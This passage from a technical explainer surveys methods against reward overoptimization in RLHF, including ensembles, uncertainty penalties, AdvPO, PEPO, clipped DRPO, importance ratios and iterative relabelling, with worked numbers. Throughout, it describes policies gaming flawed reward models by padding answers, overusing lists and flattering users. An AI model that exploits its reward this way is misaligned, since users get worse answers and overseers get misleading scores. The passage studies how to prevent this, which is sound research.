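Only the last row meets the guarantee's condition, and in that row the policy does as well as it would with a perfect reward model. An uncertainty of 1.5 is too small to cover the error of 6, but the penalty still prevents most of the damage. With an uncertainty of 0.2, the penalty barely helps.

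Pessimism also reduces reward when the reward model is right. If C deserved its score of 4, the best policy at β = 1 would use it 23 percent of the time and earn an average reward of 1.48. With a stated uncertainty of 1.5, the pessimistic policy would use C only 1.5 percent of the time and earn 0.77. The guarantee allows for this loss because the best policy here depends on an uncertain response.

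### Measuring the uncertainty

The usual way to estimate s is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their scores differ. The developer can train them on the same data with different random seeds, which change the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The differences then show how much a score depends on the seed, but not how much it would change with new labels. To measure that, the developer can train each model on a *bootstrap* sample, drawn at random with replacement from the labelled pairs, or on a separate part of the data.

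Every additional reward model takes memory and has to score every response during training. The models can share most of their weights to reduce memory use and computation. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three separate scoring layers achieved about the same gold reward as three full reward models. However, sharing more weights leaves fewer ways for the models' scores to differ.

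AdvPO, a method from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, needs only one reward model. Just before the scoring layer, the model represents a response as a list of numbers e(y), called its features. The score is a weighted sum of these features. AdvPO sets

s(y) = √(e(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(y)),

where M is the sum of e(y)e(y)ᵀ over all labelled responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal. This is the standard formula for uncertainty in a linear regression.

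If each of the three responses had a single feature of its own, M would contain the number of times each one appears in the data, and s would be about 1 divided by the square root of that number. In 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, A appears about 1,000 times and C about 20 times, so the uncertainty of C is about seven times that of A. In a real model, responses share features, so s is small for any response whose features resemble those of many labelled responses.

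Zhang and colleagues proved that the error is at most a multiple of s plus a constant, assuming an infinitely wide network. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model as the reference. The average uncertainty rose as the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's. On summaries, it tracked the divergence better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did.

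### Turning uncertainty into a reward

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. One member's very high score can still raise the mean, so the mean is not a pessimistic estimate. The lowest score is safe if at least one member does not overrate the response.

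Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. They treat the reward of each response as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², and replace it with the effective reward

±β · log E[exp(±r/β)],

using the same sign in both places. The minus sign gives the pessimistic version, which is approximately μ − σ²/(2β). The plus sign gives an optimistic version, approximately μ + σ²/(2β). Both approximations are exact if the reward is normally distributed.

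The optimistic version averages the weight exp(r/β) over the possible rewards, as a Bayesian might. The exponential makes high values dominate, so this seemingly neutral average favours uncertain responses. For the pessimistic version, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can change the reward distribution, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original. When β is large, the penalty discourages changes and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest reward.

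Suppose four members of an ensemble give C a score of 4 and the fifth gives it −2. The mean is 2.8 and the variance is 5.76.

| β | Pessimistic effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) | Optimistic effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 3.58 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.08 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −2.96 | 3.89 |

At β = 0.5, the approximation is lower than every member's score because five scores with one outlier are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to outliers when β is small. But even the variance is hard to estimate from five members; the typical relative error is about 71 percent.

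The formula gives a default penalty weight of 1/(2β), which makes the penalty stronger as the developer optimizes harder. Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary's β doesn't have to equal the weight of the KL penalty. The default doesn't ensure the lower bound that the basic guarantee requires. For example, at β = 1 and a standard error of 1.5, it subtracts only 1.1 points from C's score of 4. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear whether this default works better than a tuned weight.

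### One worst case for the whole policy

Penalizing each response separately assumes that every reward is at its worst at once. This can be too cautious, because there may be no single reward function that fits all those worst cases. AdvPO instead searches a confidence region around the fitted scoring weights for the one set that gives the policy the lowest average reward. This is a form of *distributionally robust optimization*, which maximizes the worst result over a set of plausible models. The basic guarantee still applies, because its proof needs only a lower bound on each policy's value.

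Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and their scores depend on separate features with the same uncertainty u. Penalizing each response separately lowers the average score by u. Using the weights in the confidence region that give the lowest average lowers it by only u/√2, or about 0.71u, because no weights in the region give both responses their lowest scores at once. AdvPO also subtracts the average reward of a set of reference responses, such as good human answers, which cancels uncertainty about features that these answers share with the policy's responses.

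In tests on the HH dialogues and TL;DR summaries, GPT-4 and human annotators compared the policies.

| AdvPO against | Dialogues: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 36% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| PPO with a penalty from three 3-billion-parameter models | 43% / 31% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 37% / 31% | 74% / 17% |

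Much of AdvPO's lead on summaries comes from the reference responses. The second row best measures what the uncertainty adds, because both methods use reference responses there. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the same uncertainty estimate to penalize each response, and AdvPO beat that version too. But that version had no reference responses, so the comparison doesn't show that using one worst case for the whole policy is better than penalizing each response.

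### The first tests of reward ensembles

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy in the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five smaller reward models. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented overoptimization, but using the mean score still led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with flipped ones.

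With PPO, pessimism reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty therefore worked better than using the KL penalty alone.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models for each task had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

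Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling on TL;DR, with 3-billion-parameter reward models, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 percent for the mean of five models with the same pretraining and 90 percent for the mean of five separately pretrained models. More pessimistic ways of combining the models' scores usually did no better than the mean.

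However, none of the ensembles prevented five kinds of bad behaviour. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with 8 percent of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble had learned to favour these features, so the members did not disagree and the penalty had no effect.

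### Errors that the members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain this problem with a calculation in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose judge j's error on a response is c + u_j, where c is common to all J judges and the u_j are independent with variance v. The error of the mean score has variance Var(c) + v/J. The average disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores across judges, is v(J − 1)/J. The disagreement doesn't depend on the shared error c, so adding judges can't reveal it.

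You cannot detect an error that all the judges share from their scores alone. If every judge overrates a response by 6 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 6 points better and the judges were right. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks answers. The corrections in the previous sections use this kind of evidence, so they can remove a shared error that an ensemble cannot detect.

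Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much independent information real reward models provide. In their audit, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. But they measured the errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores looks like an error that all the models share, so the models may be more independent than estimated.

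Another test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote the answers, and only 44 problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing by mean score yielded a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 13 for either the lowest score or the uncertainty penalty, and 9 for the best single model, chosen in advance on other problems. Pessimism added almost nothing to averaging here, but a difference of one problem is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

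Uncertainty estimates based on a single model's features have a related weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that methods such as AdvPO account for the limited number of preference pairs, but not for what the model failed to learn in pretraining. If a response with a serious flaw has nearly the same features as many good labelled responses, AdvPO assigns it low uncertainty. Pretraining each ensemble member separately can help because it gives the members different features, but it takes a lot of compute, and models trained on similar text can still learn the same shortcuts.

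### Do pessimistic policies avoid bad outcomes?

Pessimism may be more useful for preventing failures than for raising the average reward. To test this, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained 80 policies with a pessimistic method and 80 with ordinary PPO in each of seven settings. Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward, so training changes a response's probability less, whether up or down, when its reward is uncertain.

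In the first setting, ten 2-billion-parameter reward models supplied the reward mean and variance for a GPT-2 policy, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The average true reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the new method, a difference that could be due to chance. But the new method reduced the variance across policies from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that did worse than the reference policy from 29 to 5 percent.

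In the other six settings, a language model gave each response a range of scores. Banerjee and colleagues drew the training reward at random from this range and used the midpoint as the true reward. The share of policies below the reference fell by 5 to 29 percentage points in all six. This design makes the stated uncertainty correct by construction and rules out shared errors, so it tests pessimism under ideal conditions.

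The new method may also have kept the policies closer to the reference. Ordinary PPO used a KL weight of 1, while the new method used the variance as the weight, which can be far larger than 1 when scores run from 1 to 100. A heavier KL penalty alone would make the results vary less. Banerjee and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation, because it compares ordinary training with a variance-aware version that can move no further from the reference. A comparison at equal KL would show whether the uncertainty estimates themselves reduce the risk.

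### Pessimistic DPO

Barla and colleagues apply pessimism to DPO without training a reward model. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains one policy on each. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after an adjustment that puts them on the same scale. This is equivalent to training on the lowest of the policies' implied rewards, so a response needs support from every part of the data to become likely.

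PEPO can be used without knowing which model wrote the labelled responses. This is an advantage over DRPO for public datasets such as UltraFeedback, which includes responses from proprietary models. However, PEPO's proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, and it requires many ensemble members, such as 43 for one prompt, 100 possible responses and a 5 percent chance of failure. Barla and colleagues used two to four, since each extra member leaves less data for the others.

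The PEPO experiments used models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared their answers with those of their starting models on AlpacaEval 2.0. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and then levelled off if the ensemble had enough members. The next table compares PEPO with two other pessimistic forms of DPO, both designed for a known sampling policy, using each method's best pass over the data.

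| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These results come from a faster approximation that takes the lowest probability at each token. Sampling whole responses exactly as the theory requires took about 80 hours for the benchmark on one type of GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the approximation. All the members share one frozen base model, and only small sets of additional weights are trained for each. Splitting the data protects against errors from a few unusual labels, but much less against a flaw in the base model or a preference for padding that runs through the whole dataset.

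### Caution about distance is different

A developer can also be cautious by keeping the policy close to the reference, without estimating any uncertainty. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report that this can backfire when training continues later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, then trained each version further on the mean score of three reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on school mathematics problems. To measure reward hacking, they added up the amounts by which the relative change in the reward models' score exceeded the relative change in accuracy. This total rose from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

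This is weak evidence against conservative training, and hardly any evidence against uncertainty penalties, which the experiment didn't use. Three values in random order would be in rising order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues also made the KL penalty in the second stage depend on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

The measure is fragile because it divides each reward by its starting value and ignores every step at which accuracy is ahead. The gap between the two was negative for most of training and reached −3 million in the run with the smallest β, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero.

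Sahoo and colleagues argue that a larger β makes the policy less varied and therefore easier to exploit, but this explanation has problems too. Their own derivation shows the opposite, that entropy rises with β, and the three policies had almost the same measured entropy after DPO. The experiment still helps distinguish limiting how far a policy moves from checking whether the reward is reliable where it moves. The reward models disagreed slightly more about the most conservative policy's responses, even though those responses were closer to the reward models' training data.

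### Combining the two methods

Debiasing and pessimism can work together because they deal with different errors. Debiasing removes the reward model's bias but leaves a noisy estimate for policies with large importance ratios. Pessimism penalizes that noise, which stops the search from choosing a policy whose estimated value is high by chance.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) developed this combination in *Policy learning "without" overlap* for problems with a fixed number of actions, such as choosing a medical treatment. They compute a doubly robust estimate of each policy's value, subtract a bound on the estimate's error, and choose the policy with the highest result. The three-step proof at the start of this section applies again, with policies in place of responses. The regret depends only on how accurately the data can evaluate the best policy, up to a factor for the complexity of the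 policy class. Methods that maximize the estimate alone need good coverage of every policy they consider.

Jin and colleagues assume the developer knows the sampling policy. They confirmed the benefit in simulations and on 33 real datasets. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) describes earlier methods that subtract a similar adjustment from an estimate based on importance ratios alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) combines a doubly robust estimate with pessimism for multi-step tasks in which hidden factors affect both the recorded actions and their results. None of these methods was designed for language models, whose policy classes are so complex that the error bound could be larger than any real difference between policies.

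The choice of penalty also matters. In the earlier case, a developer uses DRPO to evaluate the policy trained at β = 1, and none of the 100 labelled pairs contains C. The estimated win probability is about 0.65, but the true value is 0.45. The standard error calculated from those pairs is only about 0.013, because the large corrections for C are missing from the data. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.62, so the policy still looks better than the reference.

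A developer who knows the sampling policy can use the importance ratios to detect the danger without any labels for C. The ratios average 6.0 over the policy's own responses, compared with 1.2 for the best policy at the same β, and nearly all of the excess comes from C. A penalty based on these ratios would lower the policy's score even when the labelled data contains no example of its worst response.

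## What happens when the policy leaves the labelled data?

A developer can use importance ratios to detect that the trained policy relies on responses like C, but the ratios can't supply the missing labels. The corrections in the previous sections compare predictions with labels, so they need labelled responses similar to those the new policy gives. This condition is called coverage, and it corresponds to overlap in the hospital example. Language models can lose coverage quickly because their responses are long.

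### How the ratios grow

A language model writes one token at a time, so the importance ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 5 percent more likely, the ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. That one labelled response then counts as much as 17,000 responses whose probability has not changed. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out that small shifts per token can make a few samples dominate each training update.

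The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of labels on the new policy's own responses that would be as informative as the existing labels. For n labelled responses, it equals n/E[w²], where w is the importance ratio and the average is over the sampling policy. In the three-response example, 1,000 labelled responses have an effective sample size of about 800 for the policy trained at β = 2, 170 at β = 1 and 13 at β = 0.5.

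To see the effect of length, suppose the sampling policy always chooses between two equally likely tokens. Training makes one 5 percent more likely and the other 5 percent less likely. The average of w² is then 1.0025 for one token and 1.0025^T for T tokens. The table also shows larger shifts.

| Shift per token | Largest ratio, 200 tokens | Effective share of the labels, 200 tokens | Effective share of the labels, 1,000 tokens |
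|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17,000 | 61% | 8% |
| 10% | 190 million | 14% | 0.005% |
| 20% | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.04% | practically zero |

In the first row, most of the information remains at 200 tokens even though the largest ratio is huge, because the sampling policy almost never picks the favoured token 200 times in a row. Doubling the shift reduces the effective share to 14 percent.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general upper limit of n/exp(KL) on the effective sample size, where n is the number of samples and KL is the divergence of the new policy from the sampling policy. The limit holds because E[w²] under the sampling policy, where w is the new policy's probability of a response divided by the sampling policy's, equals the average of w under the new policy. That average is at least exp(E[log w]), and E[log w] under the new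 policy is the KL divergence. At a KL of 10, at least 22,000 labels are needed to match one label on the new policy's own responses. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment with repeated labelling, the first-round policy passed a KL of 200, where even 10⁸⁶ labels would give an effective sample size below one.

Developers usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights in their data, but this estimate can miss the problem. If a small dataset from the three-response example happens to contain no C, the remaining weights at β = 1 are 0.42 and 1.14, so the effective share appears to be about 82 percent when it is really 17 percent. One clue is that the weights average 0.78 instead of 1.

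Xu and colleagues prove a regret bound for DRPO in which the √(v/n) term is proportional to W, the largest importance ratio of any policy that training could choose. Since n is the number of labels, offsetting a W of 17,000 could take 17,000², or about 300 million, times as many labels. To evaluate one fixed policy, they need to limit only that policy's ratios.

### What clipping gives up

In practice, developers limit the weights. One common method uses token ratios without multiplying them together, which *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes as the standard way to keep training stable. It works for small changes, because a product of factors such as 1.05 is close to 1 plus the sum of the increases. For 200 tokens, however, the sum gives 1 + 200 × 0.05 = 11, while the product is about 17,000. Developers can also drop the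 ratios. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), this adds no bias when the policy trains on its own fresh responses, but the bias grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses.

DRPO keeps the ratio of the whole response but clips it. Let w_clip be the clipped ratio, ĝ the preference model's estimate and g the true preference probability. If the developer knows the sampling policy, the direct estimate has a bias of E[w(ĝ − g)], and the correction subtracts only E[w_clip(ĝ − g)]. The remaining bias is

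E[(w − w_clip)(ĝ − g)].

The bias from clipping depends on the product of ĝ − g and w − w_clip, but only ĝ − g is an estimation error. The factor w − w_clip depends on how far the policy has moved, and more data doesn't reduce it. Halving the preference model's error therefore only halves the bias, so clipping brings back the first-order effect of that error, which the correction was meant to remove.

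The next table shows each policy's probability of beating the reference policy in the three-response example, where the preference model overrates C. It uses Xu and colleagues' upper limit of 2.5.

| β | Importance ratio of C | True win probability | Direct estimate | DRPO estimate with clipping | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.533 | 35% |
| 1 | 23 | 0.450 | 0.644 | 0.629 | 8% |
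| 0.5 | 88 | 0.149 | 0.917 | 0.896 | 3% |

Without clipping, DRPO would remove the whole error on average at every β. With clipping, it removes least where the policy has moved furthest, which is also where the direct estimate is most wrong. A limit of 100 would avoid the bias in all three rows, but it would bring back the noise that clipping is meant to reduce.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a similar failure during training. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on responses from an outdated copy of itself, using token ratios with an upper limit. The effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11. From then on, the weighted update deviated from its target, and by step 30 the deviation was 152 times its original size.

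### Refitting the reward model with weights

A developer can also use importance ratios earlier, when fitting the reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each labelled pair's loss by the importance ratios of its two responses. This fits the reward model to the pairs the current policy would generate, without new labels.

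Reweighting the labelled data to match the policy's responses helps if the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. For example, the reward model that uses only length was fitted to equal numbers of longer responses with a helpful example, which win 90 percent of the time, and longer responses with padding, which win 50 percent. It estimates that longer responses win 70 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward of 0.85 for the longer response. If the policy has learned to pad, so that nine in ten of its longer responses contain only padding, reweighting lowers the estimate to 54 percent and the reward to 0.16, which removes most of the incentive to pad.

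If the reward model could distinguish examples from padding, the weighted and unweighted fits would converge to the same answer, and the weights would mainly add noise. Reweighting also can't replace missing data. It gives the few pairs that compare B with C more weight but doesn't make them more reliable.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight, which is now a product of two ratios. If both responses have a ratio of 17,000, the weight is about 300 million. They used the raw weights only in a small test with two-dimensional actions, where three rounds of refitting led to a nearly optimal policy while ordinary PPO stagnated. For language models, they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 300 million into 1.02, and then made a second, smaller adjustment.

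In the language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged how often the trained policies beat the datasets' reference responses. After every 100,000 training responses, Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model and reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Reweighted, two rounds | Reweighted, three rounds |
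|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. With the smallest model, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

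These are large gains, but reweighting may explain little of them. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent of the time. Resetting the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 percent, and adding the reweighted reward model raised it only to 68.6 percent. Win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation of two to three points between runs, so the last increase could be chance. Strengthening the correction by increasing the exponent on the weights, to as high as 0.03, didn't consistently improve the results either.

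Resetting the reference weakens the KL penalty. If each round reaches its exact solution with the same reward model, two rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/2. Ackermann and colleagues therefore also tried smaller values of β in ordinary PPO. This improved PPO's gold score, but not to the level of their method. Several short steps may be easier to optimize than one long step, even when both lead to the same policy in theory.

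### Labelling the new policy's responses

New labels give the reward model information that weights cannot. In the three-response example, 1,000 pairs from the policy trained at β = 1 would include about 257 comparisons of B with C, up from 10 in the original data. With these comparisons alone, the standard error of the estimated difference between B and C would fall from about 1.5 points to 0.3.

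Zhao and colleagues show that one extra batch can be enough. Their argument relies on a *coverage coefficient*, D², which describes the reward model instead of the policy. For numerical ratings, it is the smallest number for which any two reward functions that the model can represent satisfy

(squared difference on any one response) ≤ D² · (average squared difference on the sampling policy's responses).

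If D² is small, a reward function that is accurate on the labelled data can't be badly wrong elsewhere. In the example, if the reward model learns a separate score for each response, two functions can agree on everything except C, which makes up 1 percent of the data, so D² is 100. But if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, a suitable sampling policy makes D² about d, however long the responses are. For preference pairs, the definition ignores any difference between two reward functions that is the same for every response to a prompt.

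This way of measuring coverage avoids the exponential growth of importance ratios because the reward model can generalize from common responses to rare ones. However, it requires a reward model that can represent the true reward. The model that uses only length has very few parameters, so its D² can be small, but it still scores padded responses incorrectly.

Two-stage mixed sampling collects data in two batches. The second batch comes from an intermediate policy trained on the first, and the developer then refits the reward model on both. Because the first batch brings every reward error below β, no response is more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the policies that matter for the regret as under the intermediate policy. This limit doesn't depend on response length, so the second batch covers the final policy well.

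The first batch needs about D²/β² labels, ignoring constants and the complexity of the reward model. With D² = 100 and β = 0.1, that adds 10,000 labels to the 10,000 that the second batch needs for a target regret of 0.001. Zhao and colleagues also analyse the method using the largest importance ratio within a limited KL distance. There, the ratio multiplies the whole requirement, so a ratio of 100 would raise it to a million labels.

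The second batch of labels is much better at exposing overrated responses than underrated ones. The intermediate policy gives an overrated response often, so annotators see it and can correct its score. It gives an underrated response less often than the best policy would, so annotators may not see a good response that the first reward model underrated. The first batch therefore has to be large enough to rule out large errors in both directions, and the developer keeps its labels for the second fit for the same reason.

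### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Some developers repeat the cycle of training and labelling many times, so the policy determines which responses the reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this feedback can lead to *alignment collapse*, a cycle in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data reinforces them.

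Correct labels can reinforce an error if the reward model can't lower the score of an overrated response without changing other scores. Suppose a developer refits the length-only reward model on the padding policy's responses alone. Its reward for length drops to 0.16, so it now undervalues long answers that contain a helpful example. The policy then earns less reward for those answers, and the next round of data will contain fewer of them.

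Gauthier and colleagues analyse a policy that anticipates how its responses will change the reward model. Such a policy would maximize the current reward plus a steering term, which measures how much training on a response would raise or lower the reward model's average score. Standard training leaves this term out. Their practical version looks only at the score of the response itself. For squared error, it replaces the reward r̂ with

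r̂ − γ · s · (r̂ − r),

where r is the true reward, s measures how strongly a training step on the response changes its score, and γ is a weight. The adjustment lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones.

They first tested this in a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model. Standard training approached the best policy and then drifted away, while the adjusted version converged to it. Each step added five new samples, and the reward model trained on only the latest 50, so it discarded each sample after ten steps. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Refitting on all the labels worked best in Wolf and colleagues' study, which also suggests keeping old data.

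The language-model test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and adjusted only the final layer of the reward model. Another 1-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the preference labels. A 9-billion-parameter judge model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the adjusted version beat standard training in 63.2 percent of comparisons.

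But that version uses the labelling model's preferences when it selects responses, and standard training doesn't. If γ · s equals 1 in the formula above, the adjusted score is the true reward. The gain could therefore come entirely from extra access to the labels, not from anticipating the reward model's changes.

A fairer version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed between its last two updates. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 3 percent of the time, so this is modest evidence for the method. The theory also has a gap, because a policy that anticipates retraining still maximizes the future reward model's score, which may differ from the true reward.

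### Short steps with a moving reference

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study a different loss of coverage, which they call *coverage collapse*, in which the policy stops producing the best responses. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to obtain a best response. In one example, the starting model needs at most six samples on average. Ordinary policy-gradient training then makes the best response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and takes exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with the true rewards and exact gradients, so better reward estimates can't prevent it. A KL penalty tied to the starting model can't prevent it either, because a penalty weak enough to allow a good final policy is also weak enough to allow the collapse.

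Huang and colleagues keep β large and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. If each round reaches its exact solution, the lost reward after t rounds is at most β · log(C)/t, where C is the number of samples the starting model needs. With C = 6 and β = 1, the lost reward is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. Every round also makes the best responses more likely. They prove similar guarantees for approximate training, under assumptions about the policy class or the accuracy of each round.

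Resets can also prevent clipping bias. If rewards lie between −R and R, the exact solution of one round multiplies each response's probability by a factor between e^(−2R/β) and e^(2R/β), so clipping only outside this range doesn't change that solution. At β = R, the range is about 0.14 to 7.4 for responses of any length.

Resets alone don't protect against a faulty reward model. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 with the same faulty scores produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.5, which answers with C 88 percent of the time. Developers therefore need new labels between rounds. Huang and colleagues assume that the developer observes the true reward of every sampled response.

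Suppose the developer trains at β = 4 instead and labels 1,000 new pairs after each round. The first round raises the probability of C only from 1 to 2.4 percent, so C's importance ratio stays below Xu and colleagues' clipping limit of 2.5. About 46 of the next 1,000 pairs contain C, enough to show that annotators rarely prefer it. Retraining the reward model on these pairs can then lower C's score before C becomes common in the policy's outputs. However, eight rounds at β = 4 are needed to optimize as strongly as one round at β = 0.5, and the developer has to pay annotators after each one.

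## Which reward errors does debiasing leave untouched?

Labeling new responses from the current policy can restore coverage, but the correction only moves the reward model towards those labels. If annotators prefer the wrong response, collecting more of their labels makes the policy give wrong responses more consistently. Accurate labels don't remove every error either, because both models in a doubly robust correction can be wrong, and searching for a high-scoring policy adds further errors.

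### When the annotators are wrong

The correction for AI judges assumed that people's labels are correct, but labels made in a hurry can be wrong. Suppose a policy can write either a flattering or a plain comment on a user's business plan. Annotators in a hurry pick the flattering comment 70 percent of the time, but would pick it 40 percent of the time if they had time to study the plan. We take their considered judgment as the truth. The sampling policy writes each kind of comment half the time, and the trained policy flatters 90 percent of the time.

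The table gives DRPO's estimate of how often the trained policy beats the sampling policy, with known sampling probabilities and unlimited labels.

| Preference model's win rate for flattery | Direct estimate | Average correction | DRPO estimate | True win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (copies the annotators) | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.50 | +0.08 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 40% (matches considered judgment) | 0.46 | +0.12 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

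In the first row, the model agrees with the labels on average, so debiasing has nothing to correct. The last row is worse because the preference model was right and the correction made the estimate wrong. DRPO correctly estimates how often hurried annotators would prefer the policy's responses, but that isn't what the developer wants to know.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when an outcome is mismeasured. If treated patients report their recovery as one point better than it is because they expect the drug to work, the estimated recovery is one point too high, even when both nuisance models fit perfectly. If untreated patients exaggerated by the same amount, the error would cancel in a comparison of the two groups. A bias toward flattery doesn't cancel, because it raises the scores of flattering responses and not others.

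The developer cannot detect this bias from the hurried labels alone. Detecting it takes a better measurement, such as a random sample of pairs that annotators relabel with more time or expert help. In the example, relabelling 100 pairs that contain one comment of each kind would measure the 30-point gap with a standard error of about 7 points or less. The developer can also add praise to an answer without changing its content and check whether annotators' choices change.

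The careful labels can then serve as the trusted labels, and the hurried ones can replace the AI judge's labels. This works only if the careful labels are better than the hurried ones. Even an expert's label may be unreliable for advice whose results take years to appear.

### Whose preferences do the labels record?

Labels can be accurate for the people who gave them and still mislead a developer who serves someone else. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. One condition for learning causal effects from such data is *unconfoundedness*, meaning that nothing unrecorded affects both which texts people see and which they prefer. This condition often fails because users write their own prompts and then choose between the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask more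 technical questions and also like technical answers more.

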